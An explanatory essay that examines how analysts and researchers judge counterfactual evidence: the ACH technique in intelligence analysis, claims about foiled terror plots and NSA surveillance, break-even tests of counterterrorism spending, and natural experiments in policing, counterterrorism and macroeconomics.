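Suppose an analyst thinks the tubes are three times as likely to be for centrifuges as for rockets. If Iraq had an 80 per cent chance of saying "rockets" in either case, that statement leaves the odds at three to one. Now suppose tubes for centrifuges had a 5 per cent chance of matching Iraq's rockets exactly, and tubes for rockets had a 90 per cent chance. An exact match then lowers the odds to one to six, and the probability of centrifuges falls from 75 per cent to about 14 per cent.

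In ACH, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and tentatively favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. She then checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, reports her conclusions, and lists future events that would support or undermine them.

The matrix gives the right answer about the tubes only because it contains the right facts. The Army's analysts did not know that the tubes matched Iraq's rockets, and thought the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. If an analyst replaced the third row with the Army's opinion, rated 0 for centrifuges and −2 for rockets, the matrix would favour centrifuges, with a score of −1 against −2 for rockets.

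ACH also gives no weight to evidence in favour of a hypothesis. The magnets and balancing machines are the only item in the table that points towards centrifuges, yet they do not affect the total. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. A single report will rarely refute a claim about one country's weapons in the way that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

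Analysts who agree about the evidence can also reach different conclusions because they disagree about when an item deserves a −2, the lowest rating. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more heavily against B. All of them give A a total of −5. The first rates each item against B at −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second uses that rating less readily, gives B a total of −3, and prefers B. The third gives B a total of −5, so the two hypotheses tie.

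### A trial with fifty analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment that Mandel and colleagues also describe. Fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, took part during their regular training. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a half-day session and then use it on a test problem. The other half tackled the problem however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

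The problem had a known answer. A captured man belonged to one of four fictional tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts received 12 facts about him, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job. They were also told what share of each tribe fitted each fact. Treating the facts as independent gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent for the four tribes, so he most likely belonged to the third.

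| Result | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average error per tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

ACH did not make the analysts noticeably more accurate. Those who used it had a larger average error than the comparison group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed an effect of 20 percentage points in either direction on the share who chose correctly.

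Analysts who used the technique were much better at judging which facts were informative, but this did not make their final answers more accurate. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

The analysts also found the technique hard to follow. Just five of the 25 obeyed the rule to count only inconsistent evidence, and most added up evidence on both sides. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when an organisation teaches ACH in half a day than of what ACH would achieve if analysts applied it exactly.

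Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the problem was artificial. Dhami and colleagues and Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That doesn't quite follow, because ACH is meant to stop analysts from clinging to a favourite hypothesis, and nobody begins with a favourite among four invented tribes. The problem also depended heavily on information that ACH has no step for. Someone who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but forgot the sizes of the tribes would have chosen the smallest one. That is a real weakness in ACH, but it is a different problem from the stubbornness that the Iraq inquiries described.

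An earlier experiment, with just 24 participants, came closer to testing for stubbornness by giving people evidence in stages. ACH reduced their bias towards the hypothesis they had first preferred, but only among those with no experience of intelligence work. This was partly because the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried improving the analysts' answers afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100 per cent. If an analyst gave the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120, the researchers took five points off each. This cut the average error of all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, a reduction of 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected answers of the whole group cut the error to 9 points, 61 per cent below the original. Averaging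 the answers of only three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging all 50.

These gains are less impressive than they sound, because averaging reduced the error by a comparable amount when the researchers fed in random numbers. The average of many random answers is close to 25 per cent for each tribe, which is off by only 13.5 points. The typical analyst did worse than that even after the first correction. Somebody who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by 9.5 points, almost matching the combined judgment of 50 analysts. However, averaging did recover some real knowledge, because it also brought the order of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it could not do for random numbers.

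Most of the analysts could not combine the information they had, even though it was complete and accurate. This points to a more basic problem than the choice of technique.

### The case for the techniques

Most of the more favourable evidence comes from other kinds of study. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong support for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. But he also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than following ACH's central rule, which is to look for evidence against a hypothesis. An experiment with 21 graduate students gave the same result. Mandel and colleagues reject the favourable verdict on ACH because the studies behind it were small and almost none measured accuracy. Support for devil's advocacy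 is also mixed, since some academic studies found it made people more confident in the view being challenged.

Artner and colleagues read a sample of real intelligence reports. Six of 29 CIA assessments explicitly used a structured technique, as did eight of 20 other CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents and four of 14 National Intelligence Council papers, though two of those four did so only in a box or appendix. The reports that used techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, which is desirable in a forecast, but the reviewers relied on their own judgment of quality and did not check whether the reports had proved accurate. Analysts who chose to use a technique may also have been more open-minded already. And every report that used one dealt mainly with the future, whereas the agencies' worst mistake about Iraq concerned the purpose of tubes they already had.

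Defenders say the techniques are meant to make analysis easier to check as well as more accurate. A written procedure shows colleagues and policymakers how the analysts reached their conclusion, so readers can challenge an assumption or try a different one. Heuer thought quality was a better test of analysis than accuracy, because a sound judgment about probabilities can still turn out wrong. A matrix might well have helped Powell if it had shown him that nearly all the evidence for mobile factories came from one man.

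But he could have learned the same thing from a plain sentence about sources, which the 2007 standards already require. Few of the reports Artner and colleagues read, with or without a structured technique, consistently described how reliable their sources were. The British trial also casts doubt on the claim of transparency. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, so anyone relying on those matrices would have misunderstood what the analysts thought.

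The fixed order of steps may be part of the problem. In a later online experiment, people reasoned better with a flexible set of tools than with either a technique that prescribed a sequence or no help. The participants were university graduates from the general public, and the researchers graded their reasoning, so it is uncertain whether the tools would make working analysts more accurate. A subsequent review of six experiments on ACH found little or no overall benefit and advised agencies not to require it. One of the two reviewers had helped run the British trial, but both acknowledged that parts of the technique might be useful.

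There is better evidence for prediction markets. American intelligence agencies set up a classified one, in which analysts forecast events and can see their colleagues' combined forecast. A 2018 study cited by Mandel and colleagues found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts reached on the same questions by conventional means. The researchers could make that comparison because events had settled the questions. Forecasts about the purpose of Iraq's tubes would have been harder to score, because the agencies were still disputing that purpose when the invasion began.

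## Foiled plots and attack-free years as evidence that counterterrorism works

Governments often defend counterterrorism programmes by counting the attacks they have prevented. Nobody can check such a count against outcomes, as they could a forecast, because officials have to infer both that each attack would have happened and that their programme stopped it. Years without an attack raise the same difficulty.

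### Three claims in one

An official who says a programme foiled a plot is claiming that people were really planning an attack, that they would have succeeded if nobody had intervened, and that nobody would have stopped them without the programme.

To show that a plot was real, investigators need evidence of preparation, such as bomb parts or reconnaissance of a target. Talk is weaker evidence, because terrorists discuss far more operations than they can carry out. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) notes that Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the 9/11 attacks, claimed a role in at least 30 plots and plans, including ones to kill two former presidents and the pope.

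It is harder to show that a plot would have succeeded. The plotters need a working weapon and the skill to use it, and even a trained bomber can fail, as the one over Detroit did in 2009. To credit a particular programme with foiling a plot, investigators also need a timeline of what the authorities already knew when the programme contributed, and must judge what they would soon have learned without it.

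These doubts compound. Suppose a government lists 50 foiled plots, of which 40 were real and 10 of those would have succeeded. If the programme was decisive in stopping a fifth of those 10, it prevented two attacks.

### The NSA's 54 cases

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Officials defended this programme together with a second one, which intercepted the emails and other communications of foreigners.

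ProPublica's *Claim on "Attacks Thwarted" by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how the main statistic used to defend the NSA's surveillance programmes spread. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" in 54 cases and helped to disrupt plots in many of them. At a conference in July he referred to 54 "terrorist-related activities", but a slide in his presentation read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee told Congress that the programmes had stopped 54 attacks. Another congressman placed all 54 plots in the United States, and a television interviewer raised the number to 56.

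Alexander himself classed 42 of the 54 cases as plots and 12 as "material support", such as sending money to a terrorist group. In October he agreed under questioning in the Senate that only 13 of the 54 had any connection to the United States.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency, examined the classified evidence and found that the phone records had played some part in 12 of the 54 cases. It sorted these by what the records had contributed, placing some in more than one category.

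| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Supplied quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Contributed directly to discovering a plot | 0 |
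| Contributed directly to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. Prosecutors never charged him with planning an attack. His case was the only one in which the NSA said publicly that its surveillance had played the dominant role. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between a Somali phone number it was tracking and a number in San Diego. The FBI identified the user as Moalin, whom it had investigated before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations. The board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

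The most serious plot was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. Zazi had trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan, and agents later found bomb components in Queens, so the plot was real and could well have succeeded. But the phone records did not stop it. The NSA intercepted his emails asking for help with explosives, and the FBI began watching his home on 7 September. *Connecting the Dots* (Erwin 2014) reports that the FBI gave the NSA his phone number only on the night of 9 September, when agents were already following him across the country. The records then revealed the phone number of an accomplice the FBI already knew about, who had been on Zazi's flight out of Newark the year before. Zazi abandoned the plot after police showed his photograph to an imam, who warned him.

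A third case, a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, may hardly have been a plot. The board says it was at a very early stage. ProPublica cites a report that one of the men compiled publicly available information about the exchange, which his contact in Yemen tore up.

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had changed the outcome of an investigation, and it recommended ending the programme. A year later, the digital rights group EFF reported that the government had not ended it. Congress ended the bulk collection later in 2015.

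Some officials had compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of Zazi's plot, the attempted bombing over Detroit or a failed car bombing in Times Square. Three misses are not many, but they are stronger evidence against the programme than a period without attacks would have been.

Officials also argued that the programme would have located Khalid al-Mihdhar, the 9/11 hijacker who telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. But the NSA already knew the Yemeni number, and the board pointed out that the government could have asked telephone companies only for records of calls to that number. Erwin adds that other agencies had plenty of information about Mihdhar and did not act on it, so one more lead might have made no difference.

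None of this discredits the programme that intercepted foreigners' communications. Alexander said it had provided the first tip in about half of the 54 cases, and Erwin considers it highly effective. The interception of Zazi's emails is the best public example of its value, but the Associated Press found that the FBI could have monitored the account under older laws. The case is therefore clearer evidence for interception than for the new legal powers.

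### What stopped 176 plots

Dahl collected 176 plots against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010. In 15 cases the attackers tried and failed, in nine they gave up, and in 24 the reason was unclear. The authorities or other outside forces stopped the remaining 128.

Of those 128 plots, 89 were domestic, and 66 of the 89 failed at least partly because of informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications helped stop 11, chance encounters with police, such as traffic stops, helped stop eight, and the interrogation of detainees helped stop seven. Among the 39 overseas plots, the most common factor was intelligence and security operations abroad, which helped stop 22.

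Dahl concludes that ordinary police work and domestic intelligence stop most plots, and that agencies rarely succeed by piecing together scattered clues, or "connecting the dots". He therefore expected little from the improvements to analysis that President Obama ordered after the Detroit attempt. His conclusion challenges the 9/11 Commission's emphasis on sharing and combining information, but the commission examined an attack that succeeded, while Dahl examined only plots that failed.

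As Dahl acknowledges, that makes it impossible to tell whether the authorities had also used the same methods before successful attacks. Informants or tips helped to stop 74 per cent of the domestic plots, but if the police had informants or tips in 74 per cent of the successful plots too, the figure would not be evidence that these methods work. Dahl also relied on public records, which probably understate the role of secret methods such as interception. His study is good evidence about how the authorities learned of the plots they stopped, but weaker evidence about which methods should get more money.

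### Informants and stings

Informants also complicate the counting because they can become part of the plots they report on. When the police supply a fake bomb and the suspect tries to use it, Dahl counts a plot that the authorities stopped early, with an informant involved. This rule is reasonable, but every completed sting then increases both the total number of plots and the number of successes credited to informants, whether or not the suspect could have found a real bomb.

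The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, kept a running list of Islamist plots in the United States. Its *Terrorist Plot No. 71* describes a man named Sullivan who asked an undercover agent for a silencer in 2015. The FBI gave him one and then arrested him. He admitted planning to attack a bar or a concert within days, and intended to buy a rifle at a gun show. His intention seems real, but nobody knows whether he would have gone ahead without the agent. By 2017 the list had reached 98 plots and attacks, and the newest entry, described in *Foiled Terror Plot Raises Number of Plots, Attacks to 98 Since 9/11* (2017), also involved an undercover agent.

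In a case involving Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, some of the evidence predated the FBI's informants. In 2006 a shop employee told the police that customers wanted a copy of a video showing men firing what looked like automatic rifles. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months, and made arrests when two of the men tried to buy machine guns at an informant's apartment. A jury convicted five men of conspiring to kill soldiers. The video makes it hard to argue that the FBI invented the group's interest in violence, though the men might never have found another seller.

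When the police act sooner, there is even less evidence of what would have happened. In 2002 the FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. President Bush described the group as an al-Qaeda cell that had been broken up, but investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack. The police may be right to make such arrests, since people could die if they wait, but they then have little evidence of how many lives the arrests saved.

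Suspects who go free offer a rough check on how dangerous they were. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) looked at terrorism suspects who were convicted only on minor charges. None of those released after short sentences turned up in a later terrorism case. Perhaps they were never dangerous, though the arrest may have deterred some.

### The shortage of evaluations

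Researchers could avoid many of these problems by comparing places or people that received a programme with similar ones that did not, but they have rarely done so. In 2006 a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which assembles evidence on social policies, found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies.

A later Campbell review suggests that the shortage has continued in at least one area. For *Multiagency programs with police as a partner for reducing radicalisation to violence*, Mazerolle, Cherney and colleagues (2021) searched for evaluations of programmes in which the police work with schools, charities or other agencies. They screened 7,384 records from 2002 to 2018 and found five studies that measured effects rigorously enough to include. Four measured effects on the agencies, such as how well they cooperated. Only one measured radicalisation. It compared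 volunteers in a Muslim community education programme with a matched group (191 people in all) and found small to medium effects that mostly favoured the programme.

All five studies had serious weaknesses, and none tested a programme on people who were already radicalised or at risk of it. The 2021 review covered a narrower question than the 2006 one, so comparing their totals cannot show whether the field as a whole has improved. But governments had widely adopted these partnerships by then, and almost nobody had checked whether they reduced violence.

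### The break-even test

Mueller and Stewart offer a way to judge spending when nobody knows how many attacks it prevents. They ask how many attacks there would have to be for the money to be worthwhile:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and reduces the risk of attacks that would each cause $5 billion of damage by 20 per cent. It breaks even if one such attack a year would succeed without it, because preventing a fifth of a $5 billion loss saves $1 billion.

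Mueller and Stewart estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before 9/11, and assumed that this removed half the risk. They also assumed that the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget removed 90 per cent of the risk on its own. Their figures give these break-even points:

| Size of attack | Loss | Extra $75 billion a year | FBI's $3 billion a year |
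|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 6 or 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb in New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

They conclude that the extra $75 billion was probably too much, but that the FBI's budget may be justified. In the twelve years after 9/11, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States, and few of the plots that came to light seemed capable of causing $500 million in damage.

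One objection is that security deters people from plotting at all. The formula counts deterrence as part of the risk removed, but Mueller and Stewart judge what is plausible mainly from known plots, which exclude any that security deterred. They reply that a determined terrorist can always find an unguarded target, and that there were few plots in the months after 9/11, before most of the new measures took effect. The small number of plots is fair evidence against a large hidden supply of terrorists, although al-Qaeda was also under attack in Afghanistan by then.

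Others argue that terrorism does harm beyond the deaths and damage, because it frightens people. A study for the Department of Homeland Security proposed valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual figure. Even if the whole loss were twice as large, the extra spending would be worth its cost only if there would be at least 150 Boston-size attacks a year without it. Mueller and Stewart answer that officials should spend money where it saves the most lives, and that the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, which killed 13 people, caused little wider fear.

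Extreme attacks are a more serious problem for the test. The extra $75 billion would pay for itself if the threat were one nuclear bomb in New York every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack very unlikely, but there is no record from which to estimate the odds. The wars that followed 9/11 pose a similar problem, because the $200 billion figure excludes them. Adding $3 trillion for a war would lower the break-even point from three attacks like 9/11 every four years to about one every 21 years. But counterterrorism spending should be credited with avoiding a war's cost only if it makes such wars less likely, and Mueller and Stewart point out that after 9/11 the United States paid for both counterterrorism and wars.

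As with other rare disasters, years without an attack are only weak evidence that prevention works. Suppose that without the FBI, an attack as large as 9/11 would happen once every 60 years on average, the rate at which the FBI's budget breaks even. Someone who began by giving a 50 per cent chance that the FBI removes 90 per cent of that risk, and a 50 per cent chance that it removes none, should raise the first probability to only 59 per cent after 25 years without such an attack.

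The test also depends on the share of risk removed, which Mueller and Stewart assume. Studies that isolate the effect of one measure can sometimes estimate this share. Until they do, the test is most useful for making officials state their assumptions. In *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026), the FBI's director asked the Senate for $166.1 million to counter terrorism but did not estimate how much this would reduce the risk. If it removed 1 per cent of the risk, the spending would break even if there would otherwise be 33 Boston-size attacks a year, or one attack like 9/11 every 12 years.

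### The FBI's count for 2025

The FBI reported 707 counterterrorism arrests and 640 "disruptions" in 2025, according to Tampa Free Press' *FBI Blocked Four Holiday Terror Plots As 2025 Counter-Terrorism Arrests Top 700*. Fox Baltimore reported the disruptions as plots under the headline *FBI says US disrupted 640 terror plots last year as threats intensify* (2026). When an interviewer asked FBI Director Kash Patel about 640 "planned terror attacks", he answered, "715, I hate to correct", according to a transcript on PolitiQuote's *Kash Patel*.

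Officially, a disruption is any action that stops or hinders criminal or national-security-related activity by a "threat actor", so it need not involve a plot. The Intercept (2016) reported that the FBI counted 214 disruptions in 2014 and 440 in 2015, when its target was 125. A rise like that could mean more terrorism, better police work or looser counting. It's impossible to tell from the counts alone how many of these disruptions involved real plots, or how many of those plots would have succeeded.

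FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that the FBI had stopped four plots in December 2025, in California, Texas, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, and credited the extra agents and analysts he had assigned to look for threats online (Fox News, 2026). He offered the plots as evidence that the FBI's strategy was working, according to IANS's *Kash Patel strikes back as Senators press FBI on threats*. In his own article, *Kash Patel: President Trump has never forgotten about Benghazi*, he counted three plots.

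In California, agents arrested four members of a far-left group over an alleged plan to bomb several businesses on New Year's Eve. A case with named suspects and a specific plan is better evidence of a real plot than one that is only counted in a total, though an indictment does not prove guilt. In Texas, prosecutors charged a man with giving bomb components and money to people he believed were acting for ISIS, as Max Bacall of Fox News reported. The wording suggests that those people were undercover agents. If so, his help would not have led to a bomb unless he had also found real terrorists to supply. Patel credited the extra staff, but he would have to show that they found the suspects and that the FBI would otherwise have missed them.

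A count of disruptions also leaves out the attacks that the FBI did not stop. Fortune (2026) reported that a man crashed into a synagogue near Detroit in March 2026, and the FBI's total would be the same if he had not. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) does list completed attacks, but it mixes them with prison sentences for earlier crimes, so readers can't use the list to calculate what share of plots the authorities stop.

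## Natural experiments in macroeconomics and counterterrorism

A natural experiment is an event that, without a researcher's design, exposes similar groups to different conditions almost as if by chance. Researchers can then use the group that a policy missed to estimate the counterfactual for the group that it reached. The simplest version compares changes over time:

effect = change in the group with the policy − change in the group without it

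This estimate is believable only if whatever decided which group got the policy had nothing to do with the outcome, and the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. The policy must also not have affected the comparison group, and nothing else that affects the outcome can have happened to just one group at the same time. Researchers can test some of these conditions but usually have to argue for the rest.

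### Police guards in Buenos Aires

Cities tend to hire more police when crime rises, so it is hard to show that police reduce crime. In a survey of 22 studies, 18 found either no relationship between police and crime or more crime where there were more police. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, avoided this problem by studying police deployed after a terrorist attack. In July 1994 terrorists blew up the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted police around the clock at every Jewish and Muslim institution in Argentina. It chose these places because terrorists might attack them, not because of ordinary crime nearby.

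Di Tella and Schargrodsky collected records of car thefts from April to December 1994 on 876 blocks, 37 of which had a guarded building. After the guards arrived, thefts on those 37 blocks fell by 0.058 per block per month, while thefts more than two blocks from a guarded building rose by about 0.023. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 0.081, which is 75 per cent of the average on the more distant blocks. Thefts did not fall noticeably one or two blocks from the guards. As a check, the researchers pretended that the guards had arrived in April, May or June, and found no effect.

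The main objection is that thieves may have moved to nearby blocks without guards. Donohue, Ho and Leahy, in a reanalysis also titled *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, point out that this would have raised thefts in the comparison group and made the guards look more effective than they were. The reanalysis compared blocks that had identical theft records before the attack. Thefts rose by 0.06 per block per month within three blocks of a guarded building, but guarded blocks did no better than blocks further away.

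The reanalysis has its own problems. Only 21 guarded blocks had suitable matches, and 15 of those had recorded no thefts in the months before the attack, so the guards had little crime to prevent. Thefts nearby rose by about 13 a month, but all the guarded blocks together had previously had only three or four a month, so thieves avoiding the guards can't explain most of the increase. Perhaps the police moved officers away from the nearby streets, although officials told Di Tella and Schargrodsky that they had tried to avoid this. Donohue and colleagues accept that the data do not support firm conclusions. The guards probably kept thieves off their own blocks, but it is unclear whether the neighbourhoods had fewer thefts overall.

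### Metal detectors and substitution

Terrorists can also respond to security by changing their method. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates policies, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but this rating covers only the kind of attack the detectors were designed to stop.

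*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined whether a policy that reduced one type of attack was followed by a rise in another. It used quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which the number of each type of attack could depend on earlier numbers of every type. It found that after airport metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose.

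The switch from hijacking to kidnapping makes sense, because both let terrorists demand a ransom or the release of prisoners. It may also have led to more deaths. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) notes that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. It describes a similar pattern at American embassies, where better security led to fewer attacks on the grounds and more on diplomats elsewhere. Some hijackers also got past the detectors by using plastic guns or bottles of liquid that they said was flammable.

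This study has a weaker counterfactual than the Buenos Aires study. It has no comparison group of similar countries without detectors, so it uses the trend before 1973 to estimate what would have happened without them. But in February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to punish or return hijackers, which may account for part of the fall in hijackings. Kidnappings might have increased anyway as terrorist groups grew. The embassy evidence makes substitution more plausible, but it does not show how many kidnappings the detectors caused.

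### House demolitions and suicide attacks

During the Palestinian uprising of 2000–2005, the Israeli army demolished 628 houses as punishment because they were home to people it suspected or had convicted of involvement in attacks. In 2004 and 2005, it also demolished 1,172 houses because of their location, such as along the Gaza–Egypt border, regardless of who lived in them. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compares the number of demolitions of each kind in 16 Palestinian districts with the number of suicide attackers who came from each district the following month.

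Violent districts had more attackers and more punitive demolitions, so a simple comparison suggests that the demolitions caused attacks. The researchers instead compared each district with itself over time, allowing for how violent each year was overall. Each extra punitive demolition was followed by about 6 per cent fewer suicide attackers from the district in the next month, while each extra demolition of a house because of its location was followed by about 5 per cent more.

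Benmelech and colleagues report these results as a fall of 11.7 per cent and a rise of 48.7 per cent. The second figure is much larger mainly because it is the effect of about eight extra demolitions, while the first is the effect of about two. The evidence for the rise is also weaker, because the rise was statistically significant only when they left out Rafah, where most of the location-based demolitions took place, and only when they analysed whole districts rather than individual towns and villages.

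The case for treating the punitive demolitions as a natural experiment is that their timing depended mostly on how long the army took to identify a suspect and get legal authorisation. Only 20 of the 628 came immediately after an attack. However, the intelligence that led soldiers to a suspect's house could also have led to arrests, and imprisoning a district's terrorist cell would reduce the number of attackers from that district even without demolitions. The researchers had no figures on arrests by district. They got similar results after excluding demolitions that directly followed an attack, but arrests could have accompanied the remaining demolitions too.

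The effect of punitive demolitions faded after about a month. Attacks did not rise above their usual level afterward, so the demolitions do not seem to have just postponed them. But the effect was small in absolute terms. The average district produced one suicide attacker about every seven months, and at that rate the army would have had to demolish over 100 houses to prevent one attack. It would have needed fewer demolitions in the most violent districts, where it carried out many of them. The study also leaves out other kinds of terrorism, which may have increased.

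Even a convincing estimate would not have settled the policy. Human rights groups argued that the demolitions punished innocent relatives. An Israeli committee opposed them partly on moral grounds. The general who led it told The New Republic that the committee had never determined that demolitions failed to deter.

### Market moves around a central bank announcement

Economists who study interest rates face a similar problem to researchers who study the police. A central bank usually cuts rates when the economy weakens, so rate cuts and recessions tend to occur together even if the cuts help. One solution is to look at how market prices change in the minutes around an announcement, because prices just beforehand already reflect what investors expect the bank to do.

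Suppose investors expect a central bank to keep its interest rate at 4 per cent, but it raises the rate to 4.25 per cent. From ten minutes before the announcement to twenty minutes after it, share prices fall by 1 per cent. Little else is likely to have happened in that half-hour, so the surprise probably caused the fall. If investors had fully expected the increase, share prices might not have moved.

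But investors may also learn something about the economy from the announcement. If the bank unexpectedly raises rates, they may conclude that its staff have seen signs of strong growth. Share prices could then rise, and a careless economist would infer that higher interest rates are good for companies. Researchers can try to separate the two effects by checking whether interest rates and share prices moved in the same direction, but a single announcement can have both effects.

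The surprises may not be entirely random either. If investors consistently underestimate how strongly the bank reacts to good economic news, its decisions will tend to surprise them after such news. An economist could then mistake the effects of the news for the effects of the decision.

A bigger limitation is that central banks care about inflation and unemployment, which respond over months or years. Researchers can check whether surprises predict these later outcomes, but most surprises are small, and many other events affect inflation and unemployment over two years. Surprises also show only how people react when a bank departs from what they expected. Lucas's argument implies that people would behave differently if they knew the bank had permanently changed its policy.

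### Comparing American states

The Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, is hard to estimate from national figures because inflation expectations change at the same time as unemployment. When Volcker's Federal Reserve raised interest rates in the early 1980s, unemployment rose and inflation fell sharply. Inflation may have fallen because high unemployment held down wages and prices, or because people came to believe that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low.

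Nakamura (2022) explains how comparing states can help show whether inflation fell because of a recession or because people changed what they expect of the central bank. Suppose Texas goes into recession and Illinois does not. Both have the same central bank, so a change in what people expect of it should affect prices in both states equally. If inflation then falls in Texas relative to Illinois, the recession is the more likely explanation.

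Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, applied this idea to data from 1978 to 2018. The government did not publish price indexes for states, so the researchers built their own from the prices it had collected in shops and other businesses. They focused on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because companies often set a single national price for other goods.

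Restaurant prices in Texas can change for reasons other than a recession. If local restaurants became more efficient just as unemployment rose, for example, the comparison would overstate the effect of unemployment on prices. The researchers therefore also used changes in national demand for what each state produces. When the price of oil rises, Texas gains jobs and its residents spend more in restaurants, but the oil price has little effect on how efficiently restaurants prepare food. Both methods gave the same estimate.

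That estimate was 0.0062, so an extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by only 0.0062 points in the same quarter if expected inflation does not change. The total effect is larger because a rise in unemployment usually lasts and businesses set prices with the future in mind. After adding a separate estimate for rents, Hazell and colleagues calculate that an extra point of national unemployment lowers annual inflation by about a third of a point.

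This changes the usual account of the 1980s. They estimate that the rise in unemployment of about five points between 1979 and 1982 lowered inflation by only about two points. Inflation excluding food and energy fell from 10 per cent in 1981 to 4 per cent in 1986, and they attribute most of the fall to lower expected inflation. Their results also cast doubt on the idea that the Phillips curve has almost disappeared. The slope seemed to shrink by a factor of about 100 after 1990 when they left in changes common to all the states, but it only halved when they removed those changes, and even the halving could have been due to chance.

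The state-level estimate does not transfer directly to the whole country. The method removes whatever all the states share, including long-run expectations about the central bank. A national policy can change those expectations, so someone who used only the estimate to predict the effect of Volcker's policy would have missed most of the fall in inflation.

Another difference is that prices companies set nationally respond to a national recession but hardly at all to one in Texas, so a state's overall inflation rate is less sensitive to unemployment than the national rate. Hazell and colleagues used local prices to avoid this problem, but they still needed a theoretical model to show that the slope for local prices equals the national one. The model assumes, among other things, that workers do not move between states.

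The size of the response also depends on how long unemployment lasts:

measured response = slope ÷ (1 − 0.99 × persistence)

Persistence is the share of a rise in unemployment that remains one quarter later. The measured response is about nine times the slope if persistence is 0.90, and about seventeen times if it is 0.95. Economists who overlooked this had found the Phillips curve surprisingly steep in regional data. The estimate of the slope is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with values from about 0.001 to 0.011. The data end in 2018, so they can't show whether the curve became steeper when inflation rose in 2021.

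### Frequent events and rare ones

The police in Buenos Aires were guarding buildings to prevent another bombing, but Di Tella and Schargrodsky measured their effect on car theft because there were almost 800 thefts to study and far too few bombings. A terrorist who has spent months planning to attack a particular building may be harder to deter than a car thief, who can easily choose another street when he sees a guard. We can therefore infer little from the fall in thefts about how much safer the buildings were.

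The same problem arises with hijackings. Metal detectors greatly reduced ordinary hijackings, most of which were attempts to bargain or to reach another country. The 9/11 hijackers wanted to do neither, and they got through airport security with knives. Someone who judged the detectors by the hijackings of the 1970s would have learned little about the risk of such an attack.

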